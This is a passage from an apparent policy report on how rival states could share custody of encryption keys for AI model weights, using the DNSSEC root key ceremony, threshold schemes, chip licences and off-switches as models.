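The test machine could act as the escrow holder. It already receives V's key, and its program could automatically encrypt that key for P when the model passes. V could no longer use the key for coercion, but V also couldn't investigate doubts that the tests hadn't anticipated. Both sides would have to trust the machine completely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

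If a key must stay secret until a deadline, someone has to hold it until then, because encryption can't measure time. A time-lock puzzle can delay access without a holder by revealing the key only after a computer has done a fixed number of calculations one after another. But a faster computer would solve the puzzle sooner, and the puzzle would reveal the key even if the model had failed its tests.

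In threshold release, any t of n holders can release the key together. Releasing it early therefore requires t holders to collude, and blocking its release requires n − t + 1 holders to refuse.

| Custody | Holders needed to open | Refusals needed to block | Lost shares it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| V alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

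Here "open" means removing V's layer, since P keeps a separate layer of its own.

In a 2-of-3 arrangement between P, V and a neutral state, two parties must agree to release the key, so the neutral state decides whenever P and V disagree. In a 3-of-5 arrangement with three neutral states, P and V each need the support of two of them, so a rival has to bribe or threaten two states instead of one. The three neutral states could also release the key over the objections of both P and V.

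Shared custody makes accidental loss of the key much less likely. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share, independently of the others, the chance of losing the key is about 0.7% with 2-of-3 custody and 0.1% with 3-of-5. The holders should still replace lost shares quickly, because after two losses in a 3-of-5 arrangement, the remaining three all have to agree, which gives each of them a veto.

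### The internet's root key

The best public example of shared custody is the root key signing key, a key pair that protects the internet's address system. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can detect a forged address. The signatures form a chain that leads back to this key pair. Resolvers, the computers that look up addresses for users, store its public half. A thief with the private half could sign false records that resolvers would accept.

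ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers. The affiliate performs the IANA functions and publishes its rules under the IANA name. It keeps the private key in hardware security modules at two American sites, one on each coast. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) shows the ceremony held in August 2026 in El Segundo, California.

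IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. Each site has its own seven officers. They come from the technical community and can't belong to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root's address list. Another seven outsiders hold recovery shares, and any five of those shares can be used to rebuild the key that protects the backups.

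The root key signs Verisign's working keys at about four ceremonies a year. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a signing ceremony needs at least nine people: three crypto officers, an administrator, two internal witnesses, a technician and two people who each know the combination to a different safe. The main steps are as follows.

1. The combination holders open the safes. One contains the security modules, and the other contains deposit boxes with the officers' smartcards. Each box needs both the officer's key and the administrator's.
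2. Three officers insert their cards to activate a module.
3. The administrator loads the list of Verisign's new keys. Either software links the list to the previous one, or a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out its hash.
4. The module signs the list, and the administrator exports the signatures.
5. Staff switch off the module, seal the equipment and cards in numbered tamper-evident bags, and return them to the safes.

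When a module generates a new root key, the administrator announces its hash to the witnesses. Staff then make two encrypted backups for each site. If a courier loses track of a backup, the policy treats the key as stolen and forbids its use, even without evidence of theft. The holders of recovery shares must prove once a year that they still have them.

Outsiders can attend as witnesses, compare the announced hash with the published key, and check every signature the key produces. Auditors examine the records, and IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions.

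The officers have less power to stop the operator than the 3-of-7 rule suggests. They make it hard for the operator to misuse the key secretly, but they probably couldn't stop it from doing so openly. Their cards stay in the operator's building, and the policy gives the PIN, which is 11223344 for every smartcard. If an officer's deposit-box key is unavailable, the procedure is for staff to force the box open. During the pandemic, ICANN says, people could attend ceremonies only remotely, so somebody else had to handle the cards.

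### The key change of October 2026

The root key has changed only twice, in October 2018 and October 2026. The date of the latest change comes from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* and *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, and from a 2026 notice by JPRS, the Japanese domain registry, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | A module generates the new key |
| 17 July 2024 | Staff import it at the other site |
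| 11 January 2025 | The operator publishes the new public key alongside the old one |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key replaces the old one for signing |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old private key |

The long overlap gave resolvers time to learn the new key. Under the automatic method, a resolver has to see a key for 30 days before trusting it, which makes it harder for an attacker to get a false key accepted by inserting it briefly. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key before the change. The operator could also have gone back to the old key at any point before revoking it.

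JPRS reports that on 15 October ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, but that it was looking into reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two such cases from user forums. An administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so email piled up. Another user found that a router's software had only the old key. In both cases the new key was sound, but the equipment had not received the update.

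The operator plans to generate the next key in April 2027. Domain Brief says the new key will use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method, and that the current type of key should go out of use in 2029. A large quantum computer could break both types, so the key type will have to change again.

### Where the comparison fails

P and V could copy much of this by publishing a script for each ceremony, reading out hashes in front of witnesses, dividing access among several people, and treating a gap in custody as a theft. The root key's officers depend on a building and staff that the operator controls, so P and V should each bring their own security module and store their own cards.

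The political conditions would be much harder to copy. Almost everyone wants the root key to work, and no participant gains much by blocking a ceremony, whereas V might gain a great deal by blocking the release of P's model. The crypto officers also have no contract that binds them to their duties, and a treaty could hardly rely on such an arrangement.

*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from a 2008 American government consultation on how to sign the root, shows a design that would suit rivals better than ICANN's. Several separate root key operators would each hold a share of the key, so no single operator could force open enough boxes. ICANN's system has one operator, and both of its sites are under American law, which would be unacceptable to a state that expected the United States to cheat.

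Misuse of a signing key is also easier to notice than misuse of a decryption key. A false signature has to reach a resolver before it does any harm, and someone may keep a copy as evidence. But P could use a stolen decryption key on its own copy of the checkpoint without V finding out.

IANA's timetable for destroying keys doesn't suit decryption keys either. Its policy is to destroy an old private key after it has been out of service for 30 days, because nobody needs it to check old signatures. A decryption key has to last until its owner releases it or decides that the file should never be opened. If V replaced its key and destroyed the old one on a fixed schedule, any model still awaiting a test could no longer be decrypted.

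### Approving new rules

A flexHEG device would accept new rules only with signatures from certain states or a large majority. *Part III* of the flexHEG series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats consensus among the approvers as a protection against abuse, with a supermajority as the alternative.

If nine states share approval, a consensus rule lets any one of them block a change. A two-thirds rule requires six signatures, so four states are needed to block a change. The two-thirds rule works better when a member is absent or obstructive, but it allows six states to impose rules on the other three. P and V would therefore each need the veto described earlier over changes to how the gateway handles keys.

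Expiry dates strengthen a veto because if devices stop working without regular approved updates, a state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider extending the existing rules when the approvers disagree. That would keep the chips running, but it would also reward a state that liked the current rules and refused to discuss new ones.

Urgent repairs are slow under any of these arrangements. If P's engineers find a flaw that could expose K, both sides still have to review the repair and confirm the gateway's new measurement. A sensible compromise would let either party halt the gateway alone but require both to approve restarting it with new software. This stops a leak quickly, but it also gives each side another way to delay the other.

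### Chip licences and off-switches

V has less leverage if P can train the model again. Chip licences could prevent that. A licensed chip works at full capacity only while it has a valid, signed, time-limited licence. Harack and colleagues point out that some Intel processors already use licences, though for commercial purposes. An embedded off-switch would build the licence check into the AI chip's circuits, so that the chip stopped when its licence ran out.

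Each licence renewal could require the chip to answer a fresh challenge with its private key, so that P couldn't collect licences in advance and use them after leaving the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that a late request could trigger an inspection, since P might have been tampering with the chip. But AI chips often break down, so a missing reply is weak evidence of cheating.

With multi-party authorisation, the chip stores several public keys and checks for enough valid signatures. If it needs signatures from both P and V, either of them can switch it off by not signing. If it needs any three of five, three holders have to refuse to sign. The same arithmetic applies to releasing a file, but a stopped chip can start again when a licence arrives, whereas a model can't be recovered if too many decryption shares are lost.

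Licences could also allow threats less drastic than holding back a whole model. Harack and colleagues describe a very hypothetical version in which the licence sets how fast a chip may run, so rivals could slow each other's chips slightly during a dispute and speed them up again afterwards.

P would take a serious risk by accepting an off-switch that V helped to design. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. Harack and colleagues note that P could run the authority that issues licences instead, as long as V could see how P used it. P would then be safe from a foreign shutdown, but V could no longer stop P from retraining.

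### After a suspected theft

How the parties should respond to a stolen key depends on what the key does.

If P has stolen V's decryption key for a file, replacing the key protects only new files. Using a separate key for each file limits how many files a stolen key exposes.

If somebody has stolen the gateway's identity key, V should reject the gateway's new statements and decide which old ones to doubt. If V doesn't know when the theft happened, it would have to question every file since the last inspection that found the gateway intact. Dated records kept by both sides would reduce the number of files in question.

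If an approval key is stolen, a quorum must be able to remove it without the owner's help. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, any three of the other four holders can do this. If only P and V approve changes, P could refuse to accept V's replacement key and leave V with a key it no longer trusts. V can prevent this by registering the hash of a spare public key when workers install the gateway. After a theft, V reveals the spare public key, and the gateway accepts it at the next restart because its hash matches the registered one.

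Learning about the theft is the hard part, and an insider's tip may be more useful for this than any device. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for verifying many kinds of claims about AI.

IANA's rule of treating lost custody as theft is a good default, but a hostile V could abuse it by reporting a theft whenever it wanted to halt P's exports. The agreement could give V a few days to switch to its spare key, after which exports would resume. V would lose no protection for new files, and a false alarm would delay P's exports only briefly.

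### When a party leaves

If P leaves the agreement, the effect on each file depends on how far it has got.

| State of the file | P's position | V's position |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and released | Has the model and can go on using it | Can't take it back |
| Awaiting a test | Has a copy that it can't open | Can still bargain with its key |
| Failed | Has a copy that it can't open | Has to keep its key secret or destroy it |
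| Open at the centre during a test | Could lose the model to whoever seizes the machine | Could do the same if P seizes it |

P can keep a locked file for as long as it likes. If V is certain that a model should never run, destroying every copy of V's key for that file is safer than guarding the key for decades. V would have to be sure of the test result, because nobody could undo this. V also can't prove to others that it has destroyed every copy, so they may still think the key is worth stealing.

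Under threshold custody, a party that leaves may still be able to open the file. If P leaves a 3-of-5 arrangement and keeps its share, it needs help from only two of the other four holders. The agreement can forbid them to help, but a government that changes its alliances may ignore it. V could protect itself by keeping a layer of encryption outside the shared arrangement, but this would restore V's veto.

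The test machine should erase the weights and all decryption keys after each test, so that there is little to seize if relations between the parties collapse. The centre's host country also matters, because its police or army could reach the machine before either party's inspectors.

The licence period determines how long P's chips would keep working after P left the agreement. If a licence lasts 90 days and training takes 90, P could renew its licences, leave the next day and have 89 days to train a replacement for the locked model. A seven-day licence would stop that training within a week. But it would also let V halt P's lawful work at a week's notice, so P would have good reason to insist on a longer period or on neutral holders for the licence keys.
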